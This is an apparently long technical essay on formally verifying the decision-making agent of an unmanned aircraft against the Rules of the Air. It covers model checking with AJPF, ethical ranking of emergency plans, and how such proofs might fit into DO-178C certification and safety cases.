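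In the first model, the aircraft changed heading instantly. Webster and colleagues suspected that this explained part of the difference, so they measured the turn rate in the simulator and added it to the model. At 0.83 degrees a second, a turn of 10.6 degrees takes about 13 seconds, during which the aircraft moves sideways about half as far as it would after an instant turn. They suggested that some of the remaining 109-foot difference might come from the time an aircraft takes to roll into a turn, which they left out of the model because of project constraints. They repeated the sweep with the revised model, and the property still held at every range.

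The first Java model overstated the separation by 309 feet, almost as much as the 320 feet by which the simulated aircraft cleared the 500-foot limit. In 2011, Cameron and colleagues had expected the right turn in a similar encounter to keep the aircraft 1,000 feet apart, a figure they called arbitrary. With a 1,000-foot limit, the error would have changed the result, because the model satisfies that limit and the simulator does not.

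The measured turn rate is also well below the three degrees per second for which Cameron and colleagues designed the heading controller, probably because the controller banks less for small heading changes than for large ones. Using the design rate would have removed only about a quarter of the 200 feet that using the measured rate removed.

The better agreement after the revision is weaker evidence than it looks, because Webster and colleagues took the headings and the turn rate from the same simulated encounter they then compared the model with. A model adjusted to match one encounter may still be wrong about others. A stronger test would be to predict a different encounter with the revised model, then fly that encounter in the simulator.

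The simulator is also a model. In the version Cameron and colleagues describe, the detect-and-avoid function received the exact position and heading of all other traffic, without the delays and errors of a real sensor. They had also not yet added wind.

### What a thousand sensor ranges add

A little geometry shows how much the sweep could have revealed. The calculations in this part are illustrations and do not come from the Liverpool papers. Suppose the unmanned aircraft turns instantly and both aircraft then fly straight. Their closest approach is

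`d = r × v sin θ / w`

where r is the distance at which the aircraft turns, v is its speed, θ is the angle of the turn and w is the speed of one aircraft relative to the other afterwards. The sweep changed only r, so the closest approach is proportional to the sensor's range. If it is 1,129 feet at 6,096 metres, then at 5,096 metres it should be

`1,129 × 5,096 / 6,096 ≈ 944 feet`

Webster and colleagues reported exactly 944 feet for the shortest range. The other 999 results must lie between those for the shortest and longest ranges, so the shortest range is the worst case for the physical encounter, and checking it alone would have been enough. The full sweep could still have exposed a programming fault that appeared only at certain ranges, but there is no geometric reason to expect one.

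The same reasoning gives an estimate for the simulator, which the group compared with the model only at 20,000 feet. A gradual turn reduces the aircraft's sideways distance by the same amount however early it begins, provided the turn finishes before the aircraft pass. If the whole 309-foot difference stays the same at shorter ranges, the simulated aircraft would come within about 635 feet at the shortest range. That still satisfies the rule, but by 135 feet instead of 320. If the sweep had continued down to 10,000 feet, the first Java model would have given about 565 feet, which satisfies the rule, and the simulator about 255, which clearly violates it.

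Other features of the encounter matter more than the sensor's range. Webster and colleagues did not publish the aircraft's speeds, but their results fit an unmanned aircraft at about 100 knots and an intruder at about 230. The table assumes these estimated speeds, an instant turn of 10.6 degrees and, except in the second row, detection at 20,000 feet.

| Change to the encounter | Closest approach |
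|---|---|
| None | 1,129 feet |
| The sensor detects the intruder at 16,700 feet | 944 feet |
| The intruder flies twice as fast | About 670 feet |
| The intruder is on a parallel track, 600 feet to the right | About 530 feet |
| The intruder is on a parallel track, 1,129 feet to the right | 0 |
| The intruder turns left by about 4.6 degrees at the same moment | 0 |

A gradual turn would reduce each of the first four figures by about another 200 feet, bringing the faster intruder and the one 600 feet to the right within the 500-foot limit.

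The intruder 1,129 feet to the right would have passed safely if the unmanned aircraft had done nothing. The group's placeholder sensor reacted to distance alone, so it would have triggered a right turn into the intruder's path. An intruder that turns left breaks the head-on rule, but pilots do make that mistake, and an avoidance system has to handle it.

The thousand checks therefore varied a factor with a small and predictable effect, while the intruder's speed, track and behaviour stayed fixed. Webster and colleagues recognised that they could also vary the intruder's starting point, speed and heading, but that this would take longer. Combining the 1,001 sensor ranges with 100 speeds and 360 headings would give about 36 million encounters, and checking them all at one second each would take more than a year.

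### Whether checking one run is only testing

Before the sweep, AJPF had examined a single run of the explicit model. Webster and colleagues argued that "even in this simple case" model checking offers more than software testing, because the model checker compares every step of the run with a formally stated property and, if the property fails, prints the states that led to the failure.

The reply describes a thorough test. A programmer could add a few lines to the Java simulation to measure the distance at every step, compare it with 500 feet and record what happened before any violation. NASA's monitors for ICAROUS do something similar during flight. Model checking goes beyond testing when it covers alternatives that a tester might not think of, but this run had no alternatives to cover. Even the sweep could have been an ordinary loop that ran the simulation 1,001 times.

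The better argument for using AJPF here is that the group could easily have extended the check. A programmer can add another choice to the environment with one more line, and the tool will combine it with all the existing ones. The new choice could, for example, let air traffic control send an instruction at any point during the avoidance turn. Writing tests for every such combination is much harder. But the group had removed most of the plans that would have made those combinations interesting.

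### More physical detail, fewer decisions explored

Webster and colleagues explain why a more realistic environment often doesn't give more reliable results. Suppose the agent's sensor reports only whether an intruder is approaching head-on. A model checker can try both values every time the agent reads the sensor, and so explore every decision the sensor could influence. Adding positions and speeds to the environment would not give the agent any other value to respond to.

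A model that explicitly includes distances allows the checker to test rules about distance, but it may leave parts of the agent unexplored. If the modelled intruder flies a path that never brings it head-on, the sensor never reports it, and the checker never reaches the plans for avoiding it. The property then passes even though those plans were never tested. Webster and colleagues suggest using several models with different amounts of detail.

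Checking the implicit model showed that the Executive eventually responds to an intruder, but put no limit on how long it may take. The explicit model showed that a prompt response keeps the aircraft far enough apart in one encounter. Together, these results do not show that the agent obeys the 500 feet rule, because an agent that waited half a minute could satisfy the first property and still break the rule.

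At the speeds estimated above, each second of delay reduces separation by about 31 feet, so the simulated aircraft could wait about ten seconds before losing its 320-foot margin. If a real-time model checker proved that the complete Executive always responds within ten seconds, that result and the explicit model would together support the 500-foot limit for this encounter.

### Proofs that cover continuous motion

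The explicit model also has a limitation that a finer sweep would not remove. The Java program moves the aircraft in steps, and the checker examines only their positions at the end of each step. At the estimated speeds, the distance between the aircraft changes by more than 500 feet a second for most of the encounter. If their closest approach were 490 feet, they would be inside the limit for only about a third of a second, and with updates once a second the checker could miss the violation.

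Researchers who study *hybrid systems*, which combine discrete decisions with continuous motion, avoid this problem by reasoning directly about the equations of motion. Platzer and Clarke, in *Formal Verification of Curved Flight Collision Avoidance Maneuvers* (2009), applied this approach to a roundabout manoeuvre. Two aircraft that come too close agree on a centre point, curve to the right to join a circle around it, follow the circle to the left, and leave in their original directions.

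The equations for one aircraft are

`x′ = d` and `d′ = ωd⊥`

Here x is its position, d is its velocity and the mark ′ means "rate of change". The vector d⊥ is d turned through a right angle, and ω is the rate of turn. The equations therefore describe an aircraft whose direction changes smoothly. If y is the position of the other aircraft, the safety condition is

`‖x − y‖² ≥ p²`

which means that the two are always at least a distance p apart. Platzer and Clarke did not give p a number, so their result holds for any value.

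The circling phase shows how such a proof can cover every moment at once. Both aircraft fly around the same centre at the same rate of turn, so the velocity of one relative to the other is always at right angles to the line between them. The distance between them therefore stays constant for as long as they circle, wherever on the roundabout they start. Joining and leaving the circle are harder, and Platzer and Clarke handled those phases separately.

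Platzer and Clarke reject manoeuvres with instant turns because aircraft cannot fly them. Webster and colleagues later found the same fault in their first Java model. Platzer and Clarke also show the danger of checking only one kind of encounter. Earlier model checking had suggested that simplified roundabouts prevent collisions between aircraft on perpendicular paths, but their model checker found collisions for other initial paths.

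The roundabout proof covers infinitely many starting positions and has no time limit, but it assumes that both aircraft agree on the centre, manoeuvre at the same time and stay in one horizontal plane. It would not apply to the Liverpool intruder, which flies straight on whatever the other aircraft does.

Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, considered an intruder that makes its own decisions. ACAS X is the US Federal Aviation Administration's collision avoidance system, which advises pilots to climb or descend. Earlier proofs about it had assumed that the intruder flies in a straight line. Cleaveland and colleagues treated the encounter as a two-player game and proved that, from certain starting conditions, the pilot always has a manoeuvre that prevents a near mid-air collision, whatever the intruder does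 within set limits. They define a near mid-air collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

The limits on the intruder are needed because no strategy can guarantee escape from a strictly more manoeuvrable aircraft. The proof shows that a safe manoeuvre exists, but not that the ACAS X software will choose it. Cleaveland and colleagues considered a direct proof about the software infeasible because its central table would create at least half a trillion cases. They instead identify *safe regions*, which are sets of positions and speeds from which a given piece of advice is certain to work. An engineer can then check whether the software gives that advice only within its safe region.

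Webster and colleagues knew of the roundabout proof but said their aim was different: to demonstrate a way of gathering certification evidence for an agent, with the avoidance turn as an example. Their method checks a program that can run, while the roundabout proof verifies a manoeuvre without showing that any program carries it out correctly. Safe regions could be used to combine the two approaches. A hybrid-system proof could establish the ranges, speeds and headings from which a right turn keeps the aircraft 500 feet apart, and AJPF could then check that the Executive always orders the turn while the encounter is still within those bounds.

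## When safe flying means departing from a rule

In 2011, Webster and colleagues picked two of their three rules partly because those two could conflict. Suppose an unmanned aircraft is about to turn near an aerodrome, where it must make all turns to the left, and another aircraft approaches head-on. The head-on rule requires a right turn, so turning either way breaks one of the two rules as written.

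### Two formulas that can never apply together

The SPIN version of the left-turn rule includes an exception for approaching objects, which settles the conflict in advance. The rule as Webster and colleagues quote it has no such exception, so they added the priority themselves.

The AJPF version omits the exception, so both of its turn formulas could pass only because the agent never held the beliefs that trigger them at the same time. In the published plans, when an object alert and a navigation instruction arrive together, the agent deals only with the object, and it probably adds the belief `changeHeading` only when it begins a navigation turn. If so, the order in which the program records its beliefs prevents the two formulas from conflicting, but neither formula requires collision avoidance to come first.

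The easiest way to test whether a set of rules is consistent is to ask whether any run could satisfy every formula. The AJPF pair passes trivially, because a flight that meets no other aircraft and never changes heading near an aerodrome satisfies both. Checking a particular program also shows that it never reaches a situation where the two rules conflict. But an agent that dropped its belief that it was near an aerodrome whenever it detected traffic would also pass this check, even though it would fly worse.

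A more useful test is whether some program could obey all the rules whatever happens outside it. Computer scientists call this *realizability*. For this test, the conditions in the formulas must be things the program can't control, such as sensor reports and the aircraft's position. Rewritten this way, the AJPF pair fails, because the program could face both an approaching aircraft and an order to change heading near an aerodrome, and no direction satisfies both formulas. The SPIN pair passes because of its exception. A careful reader can find one conflict among three rules, but the sixty rules in Liu's thesis form 1,770 pairs, and some conflicts may involve more than two rules.

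### Turning left because the other aircraft does

Webster and colleagues then considered an encounter in which obeying the head-on rule would be dangerous. An aircraft approaching the unmanned aircraft head-on drops its left wing, a sign that it is about to turn left. Its left is the unmanned aircraft's right, so if the unmanned aircraft obeys the rule and turns right, both will turn towards the same side. Webster and colleagues argued that a rational pilot would turn left instead.

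The agent has beliefs about the other pilot's intentions so that it can handle cases where flying safely means departing from a rule. One of its extra plans records the belief that the other pilot intends to turn left, then adds the goal of handling the approaching object.

| What the agent believes about the other aircraft | Which way the agent turns | Head-on rule as written |
|---|---|---|
| It intends to turn right | Right | Obeyed |
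| It intends to turn left | Left | Broken |
| Its intention is unknown | Right | Obeyed |

This agent can't satisfy the original head-on formula, so Webster and colleagues split it into three cases. AJPF verified all three, along with the unchanged left-turn and taxi properties.

The proof does not show that the new agent is safer than the old one. A fixed rule lets two pilots coordinate without communicating, and an agent that reacts to what it sees can misread the other aircraft's turn. Suppose, for illustration, that one pilot in a hundred turns left and the sensor recognises 95% of those turns. The old agent turns the wrong way in 1% of encounters. The new agent turns the wrong way in the 0.05% of encounters where the sensor misses a left turn, and also whenever the sensor mistakes a right turn for a left one. If the sensor makes that mistake in more than about 1% of right turns, the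 old agent is safer. AJPF could not reveal this, because the formulas concern only the agent's beliefs.

### Changing the specification to fit the program

Webster and colleagues wrote that the new behaviour would make the agent disobey the head-on rule, but that in practice it does not conflict with the Rules of the Air because a human pilot would do much the same. In their view, all the rules are open to interpretation, and airmanship sometimes requires a pilot to break their strict wording.

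The obvious objection is that the programmers changed the program, found that it no longer met the specification, and then changed the specification to describe what the program did. A developer could turn any failure into a pass this way. The proof for the left-turning case shows that the new plans work as the programmers intended, but it is much weaker evidence that the intended behaviour is right.

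Still, it is acceptable to correct a specification that misstates the requirement, provided the reason for the change comes from outside the program. Airmanship could be such a reason, but Webster and colleagues cite no pilot or training manual for this manoeuvre, and the law supports them better.

Article 160 of the Air Navigation Order 2009 (*Rules of the Air*), which was in force at the time of the work, makes breaking the rules an offence but permits departures "to the extent necessary" for avoiding immediate danger. The original formula had no exception, so it was stricter than the law. The article also supports the exception in the SPIN formula, since an aircraft may lawfully turn right near an aerodrome if it must to avoid an immediate collision.

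However, the law does not fully support the new formulas. It permits a departure from the rules, while the formula for the left-turning case presumably requires one. The law also permits a departure only when there is danger and the departure is necessary, but the formula depends only on the other aircraft's intention. A left turn may not be necessary if the other aircraft rolls left while it is still miles away, or if the unmanned aircraft could avoid it by climbing.

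Webster and colleagues had a better version in words: the agent should do what a rule requires unless it believes that this is likely to cause a serious problem. In their notation, the head-on rule might then become

`□((B(exec, objectIsApproaching) ∧ ¬B(exec, direction(right))) ⇒ B(exec, rightTurnDangerous))`

This formula, which is not in their papers, means that the agent fails to turn right only when it believes that turning right would be dangerous. It follows the law more closely because it permits a departure without requiring one, and it doesn't depend on how a particular program makes the decision. But an agent that always believed right turns were dangerous would satisfy it, so somebody would also have to check how the agent arrives at that belief.

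### The permission belongs to a pilot

The present rule, in the CAA's *SERA.2010 Responsibilities*, instead lets the pilot-in-command depart from the rules when circumstances make it "absolutely necessary in the interests of safety". The danger need not be immediate, but the standard of necessity seems higher. A later version of the 2009 provision, under the heading *Prohibited behaviour, directives, rules, powers and penalties*, extends the exception for immediate danger to obligations under SERA and gives the pilot-in-command ten days to report a departure. A log of a BDI agent's beliefs and plans could help with that report.

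SERA gives the permission to a person, the pilot-in-command, who is responsible for the aircraft "whether manipulating the controls or not". For an unmanned aircraft, that would be the remote pilot. If the remote pilot is watching and approves the left turn, the rule applies much as it would in a cockpit. If the radio link has failed, the software makes the decision alone, and the wording does not settle whether the permission still applies. One could argue that it does because the remote pilot remains responsible, or that it does not because a person must judge the danger at the time.

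A formula must also specify which country's version of the rules it translates. The CAA's *SERA Implementation* warns that the UK and European versions have diverged, and that provisions with the same number may contain different requirements. In Britain, the Rules of the Air Regulations 2015 and a series of published exemptions also apply, so a formula can omit a lawful departure because the translator overlooked an exemption.

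### Choosing among plans that all break something

The 2011 agent had a set response to one specific danger. Two years later, Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher, Marija Slavkovik and Matt Webster tried a general method for situations in which every available plan breaks a rule or risks some harm. They described a prototype called Ethan, an extension of Gwendolen, in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*. They and their colleagues developed the work further in a 2016 journal article, *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*.

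Ethan is designed on the assumption that the agent's ordinary plans are acceptable and have already been verified against the Rules of the Air. If no ordinary plan applies, or the agent has tried one without success, the agent requests new plans from an outside planner. The planner labels each plan with the *ethical concerns* it may violate, such as "do not collide with people". The agent then chooses the plan with the least serious violations and does not try the same plan twice for the same goal.

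Each concern has a numerical rank, and a higher number means that violating it is worse. To compare two plans, the agent first chooses the plan whose most serious violation has the lower rank. If they tie, it compares how many concerns each plan violates at that rank, and if those counts are equal, it moves down to the next rank. Therefore, no number of minor violations can outweigh a single more serious one.

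Dennis and colleagues tried the method on three scenarios based on discussions with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot. The numbers in brackets are the ranks.

| Scenario | Plans and the concerns they may violate | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| The brakes fail as the aircraft lines up for take-off | Turn left: own aircraft (1), runway lights (2). Turn right: own aircraft (1), a person (3). Continue: a manned aircraft (4) | Turn left |
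| An intruder keeps approaching after the unmanned aircraft turns right | Turn left: the turn-right rule (2). Land: the 500 feet rule (2), objects on the ground (3), aircraft (4). Return to base: aircraft (4) | Turn left, then return to base |
| Fuel is low and there is no safe landing site | Field with power lines: own aircraft (1), the 500 feet rule (2), objects on the ground (3), infrastructure (4). Field with people: the 500 feet rule (2), people (5). Empty road: the 500 feet rule (2), infrastructure (4) | Land on the road |

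In the intruder scenario, the other aircraft matches the left turn, so the agent has to choose again. Landing and returning to base both risk a collision with an aircraft, but landing also violates two other concerns, so the agent returns to base.

The brake failure shows why Dennis and colleagues did not forbid unethical plans outright. Earlier work by Arkin and colleagues on military unmanned aircraft used an "ethical governor", which vetoes an unacceptable action before it is carried out. A veto does not help when every plan breaks a constraint, because the aircraft keeps rolling while the software rejects all three plans. Ethan treats ethical concerns as constraints that the agent may break when it has no better plan.

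This comes close to the legal test of necessity, because the agent breaks a rule only if every remaining plan is at least as bad. But what counts as necessary depends on how the policy ranks violations. In the low-fuel scenario, breaking the 500 feet rule ranks as worse than damaging the aircraft, so the agent would damage the aircraft if it had to choose between only those two violations. That may be reasonable with nobody on board, but a regulator might want to discuss it.

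The method also ignores scale and likelihood. Dennis and colleagues considered only whether a plan violates a concern. A plan that endangers one person and a plan that endangers fifty each violate "do not collide with people" once. The ranking has no way to include the failure rates used in aviation safety, so a one-in-a-million risk of hitting a person counts as worse than certain damage to a power line.

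Trying the plans one after another also takes time. The agent in the intruder scenario turns right, waits to see whether the danger has passed, and only then asks for alternatives. At the closing speed estimated for the group's simulated encounter, more than 500 feet a second, an intruder detected at 20,000 feet arrives in less than 40 seconds. The intention-aware agent of 2011 avoids this delay because it can turn left at once, but it then depends on having read the other aircraft's wings correctly.

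### What AJPF verified about the ranking

Dennis and colleagues verified the intruder scenario with AJPF. They let the intruder appear or disappear at any moment, so that the checker explored every order in which the agent might try its plans. They checked four properties, one for each concern. For "do not collide with aircraft", the most serious, the property was

`□(B concern(φ₄) ⇒ B others_violate([φ₄]))`

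This means that if the agent's chosen plan risks a collision with an aircraft, so does every plan it has not yet tried. The property for each less serious concern allows the untried plans to violate that concern or certain others of equal or higher rank. All four properties held. Each check covered 54 states and took between 21 and 25 seconds.

These properties are weaker than a guarantee that the agent always chooses the best plan. Suppose that, after the failed left turn, the agent had landed instead of returning to base. Landing violates three concerns and returning to base violates only one, but the four properties would still hold, because returning to base also risks a collision with an aircraft. Dennis and colleagues noted that further properties could establish that the agent always makes the most ethical choice. In the 2016 article, they did claim to show that the agent chooses the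 most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs".

The qualification about beliefs matters because a proof about the ranking can't show that a planner has labelled the plans correctly. In the 2013 prototype, a stand-in for the planner supplied plans and labels written by hand for each scenario. It labelled the left turn as breaking the turn-right rule but not as risking a collision, although the intruder then matched the turn and the danger continued. The agent ranked the plans correctly according to these labels.

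Small mistakes in a ranking can also have serious effects. The published code for the brake failure numbers the concerns in the opposite order to the text, with "do not collide with manned aircraft" at 1 and "do not damage own aircraft" at 4. Under the paper's definition, an agent with these ranks would continue straight towards the manned aircraft. Dennis and colleagues report that the agent turned left, so either the printed numbers are wrong or that version of the program read them in reverse. Checking properties like the four above would reveal a reversed ranking, because they name the concerns directly, but they report such checks only for the intruder scenario.

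AJPF's property language could not refer to ethical concerns, so the researchers added beliefs to the prototype's agent purely for verification. They called this undesirable because such beliefs could affect how the program runs, and they described the work as preliminary.

### Who decides the ranking

Dennis and colleagues set the agent's values. They proposed a general order in which harming people is worst, followed by harming animals, damaging the aircraft and damaging property, and then gave each flight phase a more specific list. The navigator and the private pilot helped with the scenarios, but the paper does not report that either of them, or a regulator, approved the rankings.

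The ranking applies to one flight phase at a time. If two situations with separate lists overlap, the agent may have no way to compare a concern on one list with a concern on the other. This could happen in the conflict near the aerodrome, if the left-turn rule is on the aerodrome list and the turn-right rule is on the emergency list. Somebody would have to rank the two rules against each other before the flight.

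A ranking can be simple enough for experts to read and approve and still need further checking. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, give an example from their own work on a smart home. The house should evacuate its occupants if there is a fire, and at night they need the lights on to find their way out. The designers had given lighting a cost of 1, for the electricity, and people's safety a benefit of 10. The program followed a version of the principle of double effect, which forbids using a bad consequence as the means to a good one. Because lighting had a cost, the program classed it as a bad consequence and did not evacuate the house. Each part of the description looked sensible, and the designers had not foreseen the result. They could not agree on a satisfactory repair when they first published the system.

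Dennis and Fisher therefore recommend checking both that the program follows its ranking and that the ranking produces the right choice in particular scenarios. For the unmanned aircraft, they describe an emergency landing with four possible sites: an empty field, an empty public road, a field with power lines and a field containing people. The model checker tried every combination of available sites and confirmed, for example, that the aircraft landed on the road only when the empty field was unavailable. Such a check can reveal a bad ranking, but only in scenarios that somebody has thought of and where people agree on the right choice.

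Later work extended the first kind of check. In a 2019 study of a robot that protects a person from hazards, Bremner, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield used Asimov's fictional laws of robotics as a trial ranking. They used AJPF to check every combination of labels for two or three possible tasks, rather than a few labels written by hand. They verified that the robot chose a task that broke the third law, on self-protection, only if every alternative broke the first or second. Their result is stronger evidence about the ranking mechanism than the 2013 result because it doesn't depend on one set of labels.

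Finding a source for the labels remains a harder problem. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, worked on a robot with a "consequence engine", which predicts the likely outcome of each option before the robot acts. Dennis and Fisher (2018) reviewed such systems in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*. They observed that the published case studies either gathered evidence in very simple ways or assumed that the right information was already available. They also noted that most of the systems could only accept, reject or rank the options they received. An aircraft agent of this type can't choose a safe landing site that its planner never proposed.

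*Formal Raising* (2026) discusses the Liverpool study alongside an approach by Ghosh and Smith, who combine verification with deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. Their method allows for changing surroundings and several agents, and they demonstrate it on an unmanned aircraft. The 2011 head-on formulas lacked a notion of permission, which is needed because the law allows a pilot to turn left in an emergency but does not require it. *Formal Raising* proposes verifying ethical properties throughout a system's development, with priorities that people can adjust and explanations of how the system resolved each conflict.

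## What a proof could add to a certification case

A pass from AJPF means that the formula held in every run of the agent that the tool explored. To conclude that the aircraft is fit to fly among other traffic, a manufacturer needs at least six further claims, and different people would have to support them.

| Claim | Who would have to support it | What the Liverpool work offers |
|---|---|---|
| The formula means what the rule means | People who know aviation law and practice, working with a logician | The authors' own note under each formula |
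| The environment model includes every input the real agent could receive | The engineers who design the sensors, the radio and the Planner | Arbitrary messages, within limits a programmer chose |
| The agent's beliefs match the facts | Sensor manufacturers, with measured error rates | An assumption |
| The Planner and flight control system carry out the agent's decisions | Their developers, using established methods | An assumption, and a comparison with one simulated encounter |
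| The code in the aircraft is the code that AJPF checked | The manufacturer, through records of every version | An agent program that runs in both the checker and the simulator |
| The tool reports a pass only when the property holds | The tool's developers and whoever qualifies it | Tests against well-known pitfalls |

The inference fails if any one of these claims is false, and strengthening one does not strengthen the others. More work on the model checker, for example, would not make a sensor more accurate. If reviewers put the chance of each claim being false at 1%, the chance that at least one of the six is false is at most 6%, whether or not the doubts are independent. That may be respectable for an engineering argument, but it is not directly comparable with a limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, because a false claim need not cause an accident and the truth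 of all six would not establish a failure rate.

In 2014, Webster and colleagues proposed giving a regulator three kinds of evidence: the model checker's output, the results from the explicit environment model, and the comparison with flight simulation. The last two help with the environment model and the aircraft's response. People outside a university computer science department would need to do most of the remaining work.

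Even if the manufacturer established all six claims, it would have shown only that the aircraft obeys the rules somebody translated. Webster and colleagues wrote in 2011 that conformity to the Rules of the Air "is not the same as providing sufficient evidence for ...", and they offered it as "one piece of evidence". They also suggested in their conclusion that formal methods could help to show that an unmanned aircraft adds no risks beyond those of manned aircraft. A proof about the rules can contribute little to that larger claim, because some risks, such as a radio link failing or an engine stopping over a town, have nothing to do with obeying rules.

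### One negation too many

A single typing error can break the first link in this chain. The table compares the correct taxi rule with the version in Webster and colleagues' 2011 technical report, which has a stray negation.

| What the agent does | Correct formula | Misprinted formula |
|---|---|---|
| Taxis while it believes it has clearance | Holds | Fails |
| Taxis without believing it has clearance | Fails | Holds |
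| Never taxis | Holds | Holds |

The misprinted formula would reject a lawful agent and pass an unlawful one. An agent can satisfy both formulas only if it never believes it is taxiing, because that belief would require it both to believe and not to believe that it has clearance.

This is probably a misprint, because the SPIN and PRISM versions of the rule in the same technical report have no negation. The report also records a pass, whereas AJPF would have reported a violation if it had checked the misprinted formula and the agent had kept its clearance belief while taxiing.

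The conference paper gives the correct formula, but its agent also differs from the one in the technical report. The program has 44 plans in the conference paper and 36 in the technical report, so a pass for the larger program does not guarantee that the smaller one would pass. In a certification case, the manufacturer would have to keep the exact formula, program and settings for each check, preferably in files from which it also produces the printed documents.

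It would also have helped to check the formula □¬B(exec, taxiing), which means that the agent never believes it is taxiing. This formula should fail. If it passes, the taxi rule has passed only because the agent never left the ramp. A reviewer can write a similar check for any formula of the form "whenever p, then q".

### How the software standard credits a proof

Software for commercial aircraft must meet the DO-178 standard, known in Europe as ED-12. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy, Ledinot and colleagues, 2013) describes how the standard treats proofs. A developer turns the requirements for the aircraft system into high-level requirements for the software, then low-level requirements for its parts, then source code, and finally an executable program. At each stage, the developer must show that the result complies with the previous stage.

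Under DO-178B, the older version of the standard, developers verified software mainly by testing, and some projects spent up to seven times as much on verification as on the rest of development. The current version, DO-178C, came out in late 2011 with a supplement on formal methods, DO-333. Developers may now use proofs for a few of the standard's objectives or as the main evidence for many of them.

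The Liverpool properties would fit in as high-level requirements. Moy and colleagues give the example of a program that must never enter a certain error state. A developer can write this requirement as a temporal logic formula and check it. Moy and colleagues list Java PathFinder, on which AJPF is built, among the tools for doing so.

Developers who rely on testing must measure how much of the code their tests execute. This measure does not apply to a proof, so DO-333 replaces it with four other activities. The Liverpool papers do not assess the 2014 Executive against these activities, but they contain enough detail to suggest how well it would satisfy them.

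| Activity | What the developer must show | The 2014 Executive |
|---|---|---|
| Cover | Every requirement has evidence, and every assumption is known, understood and justified | The article states its main assumptions but does not justify all of them |
| Complete | The requirements specify an output for every input condition, and the input conditions for every output | The 23 properties are only a sample |
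| Dataflow | No output depends on an input in a way the design did not intend | The leftover fuel belief could have affected a later request for a route |
| Extraneous code | No code lacks a requirement that explains why it is there | Somebody would have to trace every plan to a requirement |

Completeness would be the most difficult. Moy and colleagues suggest checking that the cases in a specification cover all inputs and do not overlap. For the agent that reads the other pilot's intentions, the head-on formulas have cases for right, left and unknown. These seem to cover all inputs, but they can overlap because they are beliefs, and an agent can hold two at once, as it could with fuel levels. If it believed that the other pilot intended to go both right and left, the formulas would require it to turn both ways. A further property, that the agent never holds two such beliefs together, would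 separate the cases. Moy and colleagues acknowledge that no formal method can find every requirement that nobody has thought of.

Certification authorities have already allowed proofs to replace some tests. Airbus used proofs for parts of the critical software on the A400M military transport and the A380 and A350 airliners. An engineer states mathematically what each function must compute, and a theorem prover checks the code against that statement. DO-178B did not provide for proof, so Airbus worked with the authorities to have it authorised as an alternative method.

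The Airbus proofs concern low-level requirements. Airbus kept its high-level requirements in ordinary language and tested the assembled software against them. The Liverpool group formalized the high-level requirements and left most of the software underneath to other methods. The Airbus case is therefore good evidence that authorities will accept a mathematical proof, but weak evidence that they would accept one about decisions a pilot used to make.

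Moy and colleagues report that proof took less effort overall than unit testing, partly because it made maintenance easier. Proofs about an agent might save effort in a similar way. If each of the 23 properties took as long to check as the repaired fuel property did, rechecking all of them after a change would take about 45 hours of computer time and much less of an engineer's time. If the agent's environment changed, someone would still have to decide whether the old model remained accurate.

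A developer who proves something about source code must also show that it holds for the compiled program. AJPF has an advantage because it checks bytecode, the compiled form of a Java program. In 2011 Webster and colleagues wrote that the agent was "effectively already implemented", since a Java virtual machine can run the code that AJPF checked.

This is true for a simulator, but an aircraft would need more evidence. The check runs on Java PathFinder, while the aircraft would use a different virtual machine, so the manufacturer would have to show that the two execute the program in the same way. The manufacturer would also need evidence about timing, because ordinary Java virtual machines sometimes pause to reclaim memory. The AJPF proofs do not cover such delays because their formulas contain no clock.

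### Qualifying the model checker

A model checker can miss an error in the aircraft's software, though it cannot introduce one. Tool qualification is meant to deal with the risk of missed errors, and the document DO-330 sets out how to organise the evidence.

For AJPF, the evidence would have to cover Java PathFinder, the Gwendolen interpreter, the algorithm that tests the formulas, and the toolkit for building agent interpreters. It would also have to cover how people use this software, including the instructions and settings, such as the list of items to ignore.

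The Gwendolen interpreter poses a further problem because it is part of the checking tool but would also run in the aircraft, where it would have to meet the requirements for flight software. One benefit of using the same interpreter in both is that AJPF might find the effects of an interpreter error during the check.

None of the AJPF publications described here reports an attempt to qualify the tool. The best available guide to what qualification would involve is a rehearsal with a different model checker, Kind 2. NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* describes the rehearsal, which the avionics company Rockwell Collins led between 2014 and 2016 with help from the University of Iowa. NASA commissioned it, with encouragement from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), because developers had rarely put formal methods tools through qualification.

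The team identified obstacles, proposed ways round them and produced the documents for a simulated qualification of Kind 2. NASA published these as examples for applicants and regulators. It also commissioned a second study on the same question, led by Kestrel Technology. A companion set of examples, NASA's *DO 333 case studies*, shows how developers could use theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation to produce evidence for DO-178C. This work makes qualification look feasible, but none of it was part of a real application for a certificate.

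In *Qualification of a Model Checker for Avionics Software Verification*, Wagner, Mebsout and colleagues also tried a way to avoid qualifying the model checker. Kind 2 produced a certificate, which records the proof so that another program can check it. A developer would then have to qualify only the program that checks the certificate.

This would probably help AJPF less. AJPF passes a program when no unexplored states are left, so a certificate would have to list the states and show that no step leads outside the list. The successful fuel check had only 365 new states, and testing a formula on a list of that size is easy. But the second program would also have to confirm that the list is complete, which means running the Gwendolen interpreter again to work out what the agent does next in each state.

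With a certificate, a regulator could therefore avoid having to trust AJPF's search and formula-testing algorithm, but would still have to trust the interpreter and the environment model. Exporting the states to SPIN, as Dennis and colleagues did in 2013, brings part of this benefit, because SPIN rather than AJPF then tests the formula.

### Putting the proof into a safety case

DO-178C sets objectives that a developer has to meet. A *safety case* is instead a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment, as defined in *Automating the Generation of Heterogeneous Aviation Safety Cases* (Denney, Pai and Pohl, 2011). Safety cases were already common in the nuclear, defence and rail industries, particularly in Britain. In its interim guidance at the time, the FAA also considered them as an alternative way for operators of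 unmanned aircraft to gain approval.

Denney and colleagues built part of a safety case for the Swift, an unmanned aircraft under development at NASA's Ames Research Center. They wrote the upper part of the argument by hand, starting from hazards and working down from the whole aircraft to the autopilot and then to the code that controls the ailerons, the wing surfaces that make an aircraft roll. A tool generated the lower part from formal proofs about the code. Where the proofs relied on a library function, the argument could cite a person's inspection of that function.

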